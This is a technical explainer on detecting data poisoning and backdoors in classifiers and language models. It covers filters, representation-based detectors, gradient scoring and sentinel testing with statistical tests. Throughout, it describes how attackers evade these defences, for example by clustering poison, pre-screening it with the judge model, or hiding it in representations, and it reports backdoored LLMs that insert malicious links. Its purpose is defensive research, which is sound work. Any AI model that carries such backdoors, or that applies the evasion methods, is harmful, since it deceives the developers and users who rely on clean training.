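Defenders usually set the threshold to discard a fixed share of each class. In the experiments of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the defender discarded the most unusual 5%, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite five different filters.

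The attacker evaded filters that look for isolated points by placing poison in a tight group, so that each poisoned point had others close by. Filters that measure distance from a centre are harder to fool this way, because a little poison barely moves the centre, so the attacker calculated the most damaging points that would still fall inside the threshold. Older attacks designed without a filter in mind all failed. These experiments are from 2018 and gave the attacker the clean training data and the test set, among other help. They also concern degradation of simple classifiers rather than backdoors in language models. But they show that a poisoned example doesn't have to look odd by itself.

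Removing a fixed 5% of the data also leaves poisoned examples behind when more than 5% is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the amount removed on the data. Its filter for captioned images ranks the examples in several ways, using repeated phrases and comparisons with similar images and captions, then looks for a group that several rankings place near the top. In a test of one backdoor with 20% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time after a fixed 5% was removed, but only 4.0% of the time with the adaptive threshold.

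Averaged over 19 attacks, the filter found 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean data. But it missed one backdoor at all four poison rates tested below 5%. In another attack, it removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate did not fall. When Li and colleagues ran it on data with no poison, it removed 5–10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one. A developer who saw 20% of a dataset flagged might conclude that someone had attacked it, when the only cause was its mix of sources.

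### Comparing a new batch with earlier ones

Some poison is easier to see in a whole batch than in any one example. The developer can compare each new batch with earlier ones on simple statistics, such as the share of each label, the average length or the number of distinct words. For a label with share p, chance alone gives the share in a batch of n examples a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

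In a batch of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, that is 0.5 percentage points. The table shows how three attacks would change such a batch if the average email had 200 words. The dictionary emails contain 90,000 words each, as in the attack on SpamBayes, and the other figures are invented.

| Attack | Share labelled spam | Average words per email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 200 |
| 100 dictionary emails added | 50.5% | 1,089 |
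| 1,000 legitimate emails relabelled as spam | 60.0% | 200 |
| 50 backdoor emails added, labelled legitimate | 49.8% | 200 |

The dictionary emails make the average email more than five times as long, and the relabelling moves the share of spam by 20 standard deviations. Both are crude attempts at degradation, which has to change a lot of data or change it drastically. The backdoor moves the share of spam by half a standard deviation, which no usable threshold would flag.

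Real batches vary more than the formula predicts, because the mail people receive changes with the season and the news, so it is safer to set thresholds from the differences between past batches. Checking more statistics also produces more false alarms. A developer who checks 100 statistics every week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms a year. If the developer compares each batch only with the previous one, an attacker could increase the poison slowly enough that no single change looks unusual. Comparing each batch with a fixed batch of trusted data avoids this, although the trusted data goes out of date.

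A more detailed version of the test compares individual words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) flagged examples containing words much more common in a suspect fine-tuning dataset than in a reference one. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 5% of a separate clean dataset. The test found every example of a crude backdoor that used the inserted word "BadMagick", with no false positives.

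The researchers then tried the word test on poison they had made themselves. For example, they told a language model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and then deleted every answer with a recognisable reference to the country. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, but models trained on them often named the United Kingdom when asked for a favourite. The word test flagged 4–5% of this poison and 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it did little better than picking examples at random. After filtering, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 54% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead.

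This attack needs far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, and in a follow-up test the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider with 250 web pages could not carry it out, but a supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning dataset could.

### A language model as judge

A developer can also ask a language model whether each example looks suspicious. The score is the model's rating or its yes-or-no verdict. The developer can make the test stricter or looser by changing the cut-off, or by asking several times and counting how often the model flags the example. Unlike the other tests, this one can take into account what a text means, so it can detect an answer that helps with a crime, or a set of reviews that all praise one company, even if the wording is different every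 time.

Draganov and colleagues gave a judge 1,000 examples from a dataset, asked it to identify suspicious themes, and had it remove every example that matched one. It caught all the "BadMagick" examples, with a false positive rate of 6%. In a harder test, on a dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge received a description of the attack in advance and found all the poison, while counting words found none.

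The judge failed to detect most of the poison that instilled hidden preferences for the United Kingdom and three other subjects. Without a description of the attack, it flagged at most 1.2% of the poison, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. With a full description, including the subject and how the poison was made, it flagged at most 5.8%. The attackers had used the same model to screen their poison and discarded every example it rejected, so the remaining examples had already passed a very similar test. A version with a trigger also survived the judge's filtering, and models trained on the filtered data favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan.

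Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a dataset of 5,040 benign maths examples and 100 poisoned ones, a size that a company might collect from its users. The poisoned examples taught the model to produce maths questions on request, so that the attacker could later get it to repeat questions that other users had contributed. This attack was neither a classic backdoor nor degradation.

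One experiment compared ten configurations for finding poisoned examples: three anomaly detectors, each run on the instructions, the responses and the two together, plus a language model as judge. The detectors were set to flag 2% of the examples, the true poison rate, which a real defender would not know. Five of the ten configurations found no poisoned examples. The judge found 4.1% of them, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The best detector, which looked only at the responses, found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

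An example flagged by that last detector is far more likely to be poisoned than one flagged in the web corpus, because about one example in 50 was poisoned to begin with. A reviewer would need to read only about 100 flagged examples to find nearly 40 poisoned ones, strong evidence of an attack. Deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest would still be a mistake, because about 60 poisoned examples would remain. In another experiment by Furukawa and Oprea, just 50 were enough to make one model repeat 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

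## Using a trained model to find poisoned examples

Poisoned examples that look ordinary must still teach the model something that the clean data does not, so a developer can train a model on the suspect data, keep it away from users, and examine how it processes each training example. The developer usually examines the representation, the vector of internal activations that the model computes for an input.

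An attacker can poison a small photograph of an aeroplane by changing one pixel and relabelling the image "bird". The changed pixel is a tiny part of the image, but it is the only part that supports the label, so training rewards the model for amplifying it. In the model's later layers, the representations of aeroplanes labelled as birds can end up well apart from those of real birds. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found this separation. Its method could find the poisoned images from the representations but not from the raw pixels.

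### Clusters and directions

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and others published in 2018, is one of the earliest methods of this type. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations in the final layer.
3. Split these vectors into two groups, so that each vector is closer to the average of its own group than to that of the other.
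4. Flag the smaller group, then repeat the process for every other label.

The third step produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. In a clean class of cat photos, the groups might be close-ups and distant shots. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer clustering filters on unpoisoned question-answering datasets. One discarded 48% of a dataset, and the other discarded 43% of a different one.

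Tran and colleagues' method, spectral signatures, looks for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, the developer averages the representations and subtracts the average from each one. Next comes the direction v in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. If R(x) is the representation of an example and R̂ the average, the example's score is

((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples in each class and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer thinks possible.

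Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the model, the trigger's success rate was usually within about one percentage point of its accidental success rate in a clean model. The method worked best against strong backdoors. In the main tests, at most 4 poisoned images remained when the backdoor had worked on at least 95% of triggered images before removal. The weakest backdoor had worked on 74%, and 57 of its 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still cut its success rate to 2%.

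The filter was much better at cleaning the dataset than at identifying poison. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, so at least 93% of the removed images are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%, so losing the clean images did little harm. Losing them would do more harm in a dataset with few examples of each kind.

### How much poison makes a visible direction

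Suppose 1,000 examples share a label, their representations have 100 dimensions, and the clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. A share ε of the examples is poison, displaced from the clean average by a distance D, all in the same direction. The poison adds this much to the variance in that direction:

ε(1 − ε)D²

With 5% poison and a displacement of 4, the addition is

0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76

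In a finite sample, chance makes some directions look more variable than others, and a small addition gets lost among them. A result in random matrix theory gives the limit. It is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved a version of it in 2005. For n examples with d dimensions, the added variance has to exceed about

√(d / n) = √(100 / 1000) ≈ 0.32

The poison is well above this limit, so its direction should stand out. If the developer found the direction exactly, removing the 75 highest-scoring examples would catch about 47 of the 50 poisoned examples and lose about 28 clean ones. In practice, the estimated direction would be slightly off, so the developer would catch fewer.

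At 0.1% poison, or a single example here, the addition is only 0.016, about a twentieth of the limit. That example would have to be about 18 away from the clean average, instead of 4, to produce a visible direction.

Tran and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, that the scores separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean examples. It requires

D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With a variance of 1 and 5% poison, D has to be at least 11, and with 0.1% poison it has to be at least 77. The method can work at smaller distances, but then nothing guarantees it.

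### Whitening and neighbours

Real representations vary more in some directions than in others. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, was 1,194 for clean bird images. Adding poisoned aeroplanes raised it to 1,613, so the poison determined the main direction. But suppose the clean birds had a variance of 9 in one direction because some were flying and others perched. A poisoned direction with a variance of 1.76, as in the example above, would then go unnoticed.

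SPECTRE, which Hayase and others published in 2021, deals with this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the natural direction shrinks from 9 to 1 and the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 1.76, so the poison stands out again. But the developer has to estimate how the clean data varies from a dataset that contains poison. An ordinary estimate would include the variance added by the poison, so whitening would shrink the poisoned direction to 1 as well and hide the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates, which a small group of unusual examples cannot change much.

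Another approach compares each example with its neighbours. Deep k-NN, from 2020, finds the k training examples with the most similar representations and flags the example if its label differs from their most common label. This suits clean-label attacks, such as one that alters a picture of a frog until its representation sits among those of aeroplanes. The method flags the picture because most of its neighbours are labelled "aeroplane", even though its own label, "frog", is correct.

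### The older methods in recent tests

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of code. The triggers were changes to a program's text that did not affect the program's behaviour, and the payload was a fixed, false description. They tried three types of trigger, each at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and all nine backdoors worked on 100% of triggered inputs when there was no defence.

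With the settings that most earlier studies used, the filter stopped four of the nine backdoors completely and reduced another's success rate to 39%. The other four still worked at least 98% of the time. The filter stopped all three backdoors at the lowest poison rate, which seems to contradict the variance example. But Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of the data in every test, so at a poison rate of 1% the filter could be very imprecise and still catch nearly all the poisoned examples.

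Better settings helped in some cases. One backdoor fell from 100% to 4%, but another stayed at 99% even with the best of the 28 settings. The researchers found the best settings by retraining the model for each one and testing it with the known trigger, which a real defender could not do. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, the usual settings left the three backdoors at 25%, 100% and 100%, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

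Recall was a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. One reason is that if 10% of a dataset is poison, a filter with 90% recall still leaves poison equal to 1% of the original dataset, which was enough to plant any of the backdoors in this study.

### Starting from a few confirmed examples

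Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several older methods with one that needs more help. SAGE assumes that somebody has already examined a few training examples and confirmed which are clean and which are poisoned. It then scores every other example by its similarity to them:

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the new example's representation and that of confirmed example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes any example that scores at least 0.5. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to two confirmed poisons and 0.5 to 20 confirmed clean images. With τ set to 10, it scores 0.85 and SAGE removes it, even though there are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones.

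The representations come from a model trained on a different set of images, so the poison cannot affect them. Han and colleagues used two confirmed clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. They first tested SAGE on three attacks that need no trigger and change the model's answer to one chosen image, each using 500 clean-label poisons. SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons on average, with a false positive rate of 0.6–1%, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

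Deep k-NN found only 4–44% of the same poison but still reduced the attacks' success rate to 20% or less, perhaps because the images it removed were the most influential.

The next table shows how often four clean-label backdoors still worked after filtering and retraining. The poison made up 1% of the training set.

| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
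| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering beat the other two methods on Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other attacks. The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison according to how much each one helps the backdoor. SAGE was more consistent, but the backdoors still worked 27–46% of the time, which is still dangerous. The comparison favours SAGE, because only SAGE was given examples already confirmed as poisoned.

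Finding those poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of clean-label poison. SAGE is therefore most useful after something else, such as suspicion of a supplier, has led investigators to a few poisoned examples. The confirmed clean images also have to cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random, SAGE mistakenly removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean images.

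SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. It found half of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% (6 of 20 trials) to 10% (2 of 20).

### Looking at what each example would teach

GradSentry examines gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would make the example's answer more likely. Zhao and colleagues compute it before fine-tuning, so they don't have to train on the suspect data. They use only the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.

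The gradient is a large table of numbers, and its singular values show how much of it lies along each of its main directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest values from part of the table and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

If all the shares are equal, the score is 1. If one direction has 85% and the other fifteen have 1% each, it is 0.30. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model has already learned, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while a poisoned example trains the model on both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload, which spreads the gradient across more directions. The method plots all the scores and sets its threshold in the gap between the low and high groups. If there is no clear gap, it uses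 0.7.

The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with four backdoors and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples. One backdoor used a biblical writing style as its trigger, and the others used inserted words or sentences. With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry had a recall of 100% in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor, and none of the backdoors worked after fine-tuning on the filtered data. Recall was still 100% with 1% of the data poisoned, or about 34 to 50 examples.

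False positives varied much more. On a dataset of web questions called WebQA, the false positive rate was 8–10%, and over 40% of the flagged examples were clean. On the other three datasets it was at most about 0.6%. GradSentry also discarded less clean data than the clustering filters when there was no poison to find:

| Dataset without poison | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% |
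| FreebaseQA | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 0.06% |
| Natural Questions | 0.6% |

The perfect recall may be partly due to the payload, which in every attack was an invitation to click on a malicious link, added to the end of the answer. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token, so adding a long, unexpected phrase to a short factual answer could spread the gradient out whether or not a trigger was present. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another might be harder to detect.

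Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by adding ordinary sentences to the questions and keeping more of the correct answer. Recall stayed at 100%, but the examples still contained the malicious link. They acknowledge that an attacker could design examples to minimise the score directly, and leave testing this to future work.

### Captioned images and frozen encoders

TraceGuard, the adaptive filter for captioned images, also avoids training on the suspect data. It uses CLIP, an existing model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. Some of its rankings extend the neighbour check to captions by finding the ten images most similar to each picture and measuring how closely their captions match its own. A photograph of a boat captioned "a ripe banana" would match poorly, because its neighbours are other boats with captions about boats. TraceGuard also runs the comparison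 the other way, from similar captions to their images.

Li and colleagues tested whether such signs reflect what the model learns from the poison. They made weaker versions of five attacks without changing the share of poisoned examples. As the attacks grew stronger, the poisoned examples moved further from the clean ones. No single measurement worked for all five attacks, so TraceGuard combines several. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best measurement caught every poisoned example in one attack but only 28% in another.

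A follow-up experiment showed that one attack had survived the filter because TraceGuard missed some of the poison. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time when the researchers removed only the poison TraceGuard had found, but less than 2% of the time when they removed all the poison.

### Can an attacker avoid leaving a trace?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues cite work by Qi and others (2023) in which attackers made these representations similar while keeping the backdoor working. One way to do this is to add training examples that contain the trigger but have the correct label. The model then has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so its representations of poisoned examples stay closer to those of clean ones.

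Hiding the poison may also weaken it, and Li and colleagues' tests of TraceGuard partly support this. Against one backdoor, altering the images and varying the attacker's wording reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but also reduced the backdoor's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. Another backdoor lost much less of its effectiveness. Using only two alternative phrasings reduced TraceGuard's recall to 13% and raised that backdoor's success rate after filtering from less than 2% to 16%. An attacker who can test different versions in advance would pick one like the second.

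In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj and others point out that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a rare natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Suppose a fruit importer joins the company in our spam filter example, and 50 legitimate messages about tamarinds enter the training data. A clean-label attacker could have sent the same 50 messages. The dataset would be identical, so every test on the data or the trained model would give the same result.

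A detector therefore needs extra information or an assumption. SAGE uses confirmed examples, and provenance records might show that the messages came from a real customer. Khaddaj and others build a detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. That assumption is reasonable for a crude backdoor, but a careful attacker could try to violate it.

The developer does not always need to know who caused the problem. If the filter has learned to pass any message that mentions tamarinds, a spammer can exploit that rule even if the filter learned it by accident from the importer's mail, so the developer should fix it either way. Deleting the examples could be the wrong fix, because the filter might then block the importer's mail. Adding spam that contains the word would weaken the rule without removing legitimate mail from the data.

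### Small datasets, large corpora and general damage

These methods suit fine-tuning sets better than web-scale corpora, mainly because a small number of poisoned examples gets lost in a large dataset. Return to the variance example, with 250 poisoned examples at a distance of 4 in a dataset of n. They add about 4,000 / n to the variance in their direction, while the noise limit is 10 / √n. As the dataset grows, the poison's contribution shrinks faster than the noise does, and the two are equal when

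4,000 / n = 10 / √n, or n = 160,000

In a larger dataset, the poison no longer produces a visible direction. A corpus of 100 million documents is more than 600 times that size, yet 250 poisoned documents can still be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

Pretraining text also lacks the class labels that activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on to compare examples within a class. A developer could group documents by subject, but each group would contain far more natural variety than a set of bird photographs. Tran and colleagues found that their method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, which is a mild version of this problem.

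Training on the suspect data first is cheap for a small classifier but very expensive for a frontier model. A developer could use a smaller model for the check, but it might not learn the same backdoor. GradSentry avoids this cost, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one processor would need 23 to 58 days to check 100 million short documents, which a large developer could easily afford. But GradSentry's lowest false positive rate on a clean dataset was 0.06%, and even at that rate it would flag about 60,000 clean documents. The paper says that using GradSentry for pretraining needs further study.

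In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, the same rate produces about 3 false alarms, and 50 poisoned examples make up 1% of the data. A developer can run several of these methods on a set this small, read all the flagged examples, and retrain without them.

The experiments in this section all concern backdoors or attacks on chosen inputs. The detection methods will probably work less well against untargeted degradation. Backdoor poison pushes the model towards one payload, which tends to give the poisoned examples something in common. Random label errors push it in many directions, and their displacements can cancel out. If the average displacement is zero, the ε(1 − ε)D² term is zero too, however much poison there is. Heavy poisoning can also mislead activation clustering, which treats the smaller group as poisoned, because that group may be the clean one.

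The neighbour check is more promising against flipped labels. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random in a dataset with two classes, and an example's 15 nearest neighbours all truly belong to its class. Most of the neighbours' labels will be wrong in only about one in 30,000 cases, so the check should find almost every flipped label. If the attacker flips 40%, most of the neighbours' labels will be wrong 21% of the time, so the check will miss about a fifth of the flipped labels and flag about a fifth of the correct ones. The representations should come from a trusted model, because a network that has memorised the flipped labels may place those examples near the class they are falsely labelled as. Fluent text full of false statements has no labels to compare, so a developer would have to check its claims against a trusted source.

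## Checking sentinel inputs after every retraining

Poison that gets past every test on the data may still change the model's answers, so developers also test each newly trained model. They usually keep a fixed set of sentinel inputs out of training, run every new model on them, and compare its outputs with the expected outputs on record.

Spam filters need this kind of check because spammers try to corrupt them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to corrupt Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein recommends building a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label correctly before launch, and comparing each new classifier with the previous one.

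### Building the set

A sentinel set needs several kinds of input, because each reveals a different problem. The table gives examples for the spam filter with the "tamarind" backdoor.

| Kind of input | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | A random sample of past mail, labelled by staff | The staff's label |
| High-stakes subjects | Invoices, medical letters, court notices | Legitimate |
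| Past failures | A customer's email that an earlier version blocked | Legitimate |
| Suspected triggers | Known spam with "tamarind" added | Spam |
| Near-misses | The same spam with "tamarinds" or "tamarillo" added | Spam |

Suspected triggers can come from odd phrases found in tests on the data, or from published attacks. It helps to run each message with and without the suspected word. If the filter blocks the message without the word and passes the one with it, the word made the difference. Testing similar strings also helps when the developer's guess is slightly wrong, since Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling a trigger sometimes set off a backdoor.

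The model's scores are worth recording as well as its final answers. If a spam message's probability of being legitimate rises from 2% to 45%, the filter still blocks it, but a little more poison could let it through. A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so its sentinels need a scoring rule. The rule might check whether an answer gives the right maximum dose of a drug, or whether an agent ran a command outside an approved list.

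The sentinel set has to stay secret because an attacker who knows it can add training examples that keep those answers correct while damaging others. Sentinels can also leak into training by accident. For example, if a company trains on its users' conversations, an employee who tests the sentinels through the public product may put them into the next dataset. Before each run, the developer should search the training data for exact and near copies of the sentinels. OWASP's *General controls*, guidance from a security non-profit, recommends storing test data separately from training data so that an attacker is less likely to reach both.

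### Deciding what blocks a release

OWASP recommends testing after every training, retraining or fine-tuning, and again before deployment. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before retraining, write down which results will block the release and who may overrule them.
2. Run the new model, the previous version and a fixed early reference model on the whole set, using the same software, hardware and settings.
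3. Count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, both overall and for each subject.
4. Apply the statistical tests agreed in advance.
5. If the model fails, keep the previous version in service while someone investigates.

Using the same settings for each check matters because answers can change even when the model does not. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged language model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions. Rounding errors caused 1.3% of the answers to switch between correct and incorrect. Changing the software or hardware caused up to 2.8% to switch, although overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points.

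Setting the rules in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result on the day of a release. The rules should also limit repeat tests, because a damaged model with a 50% chance of passing each test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Besides blocking the release, OWASP's list of possible responses includes limiting the model to lower-risk tasks and adding human review of its outputs.

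### Comparing with an early model

Comparing each model only with the last one can miss slow poisoning, just as it can with batches of data. Suppose a rule blocks any release whose accuracy is more than 1 point below its predecessor's. If an attacker lowers accuracy by 0.4 points with each weekly release, every release will pass, and after ten weeks the filter will have lost 4 points. If the rule instead compares each release with a fixed reference model, it will block the third one, which is 1.2 points below the reference.

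The early model has to predate the suspected poisoning, and the provenance records can help establish whether it does. If both models contain the same backdoor, their outputs will match on triggered inputs and the comparison will not reveal it. The recorded expectations offer some protection because they do not depend on either model.

Reference models also go out of date as mail changes. Before replacing one, the developer should compare the new model's answers with the old one's and review every difference. Otherwise the new reference could make the accumulated damage look normal.

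Bursztein also suggests a "dark launch", in which the new classifier processes live traffic alongside the old one but its decisions have no effect. The developer does not need correct labels for all this mail, because staff can read a sample of the messages on which the two classifiers disagree.

### Detecting a small fall in accuracy

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm (its significance level). If each model answers a different random set of questions, the number needed per model is

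n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next term is the combined variance of the two models' answers, and 0.01 is the drop to be detected.

Giving both models the same questions reduces this number considerably. Most of the uncertainty in an accuracy score comes from whether the sample happened to contain hard or easy questions, and that affects both models equally. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore ignores every question on which the models are both right or both wrong. If b answers turned wrong and c turned right, the statistic is

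(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that after retraining, 60 of 3,000 sentinel answers change from right to wrong and 30 change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. The statistic is 30² / 90 = 10. If the models were equally good, the probability of a difference this large would be about 0.002. An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would get about 0.2 from the same results and would probably dismiss the fall.

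When 3% of answers differ, as here, about 2,350 sentinels are enough for 80% power. If 9% differ, about 7,050 are needed, because the additional harmless changes make the fall harder to detect.

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test. If two models are equally good, each changed answer is as likely to turn wrong as right, like a coin toss. The developer can therefore calculate the probability of at least 60 heads in 90 tosses, which is about 0.1%. This version checks only for a drop in accuracy, so its probability is about half that of the ordinary test.

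The exact version of McNemar's test matters most when few answers change. If five answers go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right, McNemar's formula gives a p-value of 0.025, but the exact two-sided test gives 0.0625. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares ways of detecting machine-written reviews, uses the exact test whenever fewer than 25 answers differ.

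Counting changed answers is not enough by itself. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of the same model that ran at lower numerical precision. One changed 9.0% of the answers and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, which the test detected easily. The other changed 8.7%, but about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and its accuracy did not fall.

### Measuring normal variation

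McNemar's test can show that two models differ, but not that poison caused the difference. Training twice on the same clean data produces different models if the examples come in a different random order. With a large sentinel set, the test can detect these harmless differences too.

To measure them, the developer can retrain several times on trusted data and change only the random order and starting values. Suppose five such models score 90.2%, 89.8%, 90.1%, 89.6% and 90.3% on the sentinels. Their average is 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. A 95% range for one more clean model is

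90.0 ± 2.78 × 0.29 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 90.0 ± 0.9

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. A new model that scores 89.3% is within this range, even if it is significantly worse than its predecessor by McNemar's test. The developer might investigate such a result but block the release only if the score falls outside the range. The same calculation works for a single subject, where scores usually vary more.

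Changes in the data from week to week add further variation, so the developer should also look at how much past releases differed. Repeating a large language model's pretraining several times would cost too much. The developer can repeat the final fine-tuning stage instead, but this leaves out any variation from pretraining.

More detailed statistical methods can separate these effects. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources and estimate each question's difficulty. A NIST draft on benchmark testing also recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error with each score, according to Executive Gov.

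### Testing many subjects

Poison aimed at one subject hardly changes the overall score, so each important subject needs its own test. But running many tests produces false alarms. With 40 subjects, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subject is tested at the 0.125% level. In the exact test, reaching that level takes at least ten answers that turn wrong and none that turn right, since 1 / 2¹⁰ is about 0.1%. Ten answers are a fall of 20 points for a subject with 50 sentinels but only 2 points for one with 500. With 500 sentinels, though, a few answers would probably turn right by chance, and the fall would have to be larger.

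A developer can therefore write more sentinels for the subjects where errors would do the most harm, or set a less strict threshold for them. For example, the developer could split half of the 5% evenly among the five most important subjects. Each would then have a threshold of 0.5%, which eight wrong answers would meet.

Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to combine the results of many subjects:

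- The pooled test adds up the changed answers from all subjects and applies one exact test. It works best when the model has become worse at everything, as in untargeted degradation.
- The max drop test takes the subject with the most significant fall and simulates how large the worst fall would be by chance. It suits poison aimed at a single subject.
- Fisher's method combines the probabilities from the separate tests and is a compromise between the other two.

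The choice of test mattered for one of their compressed models. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The max drop test gave 0.014, so the model had probably become worse on at least one of the six benchmarks.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a probability below 5%, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. They report detecting a fall of about 0.3 points. The lowest of the three probabilities for that model was 2.5%, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for three tests, so the evidence for such a small fall is fairly weak.

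One suggested way to save time is to remove questions whose scores never change when the model answers repeatedly with some randomness. On one benchmark, this removed nearly half the questions and kept most of those whose scores changed after the model was compressed. This would be a mistake for a sentinel set. A question that clean models always answer correctly is one of the best places to look for poison, because even a single wrong answer is suspicious.

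### Finding a rare output

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it may produce a payload only occasionally, even when the trigger is present. If the payload appears with probability q in each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a payload appears about once in 1,000 draws, a developer needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer takes 3,000 draws and sees no failure, the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives this upper limit.

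One of Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents produced its payload in only 0.07% of tries. Even with the trigger in every prompt, a tester would need about 4,300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

Many different prompts make a better test than a few repeated ones, because some prompts may never produce the payload. A hundred prompts with 30 draws each give 3,000 draws but cover only a hundred situations. The 0.1% limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so 3,000 harmless answers to questions about cooking provide almost no evidence about how the model handles bank transfers.

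### Testing new data by training on it

Sentinels can also help a developer decide whether to accept new data. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a check in 2008, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The developer trains one model without the new data and another with it, then rejects the data if the second model performs much worse.

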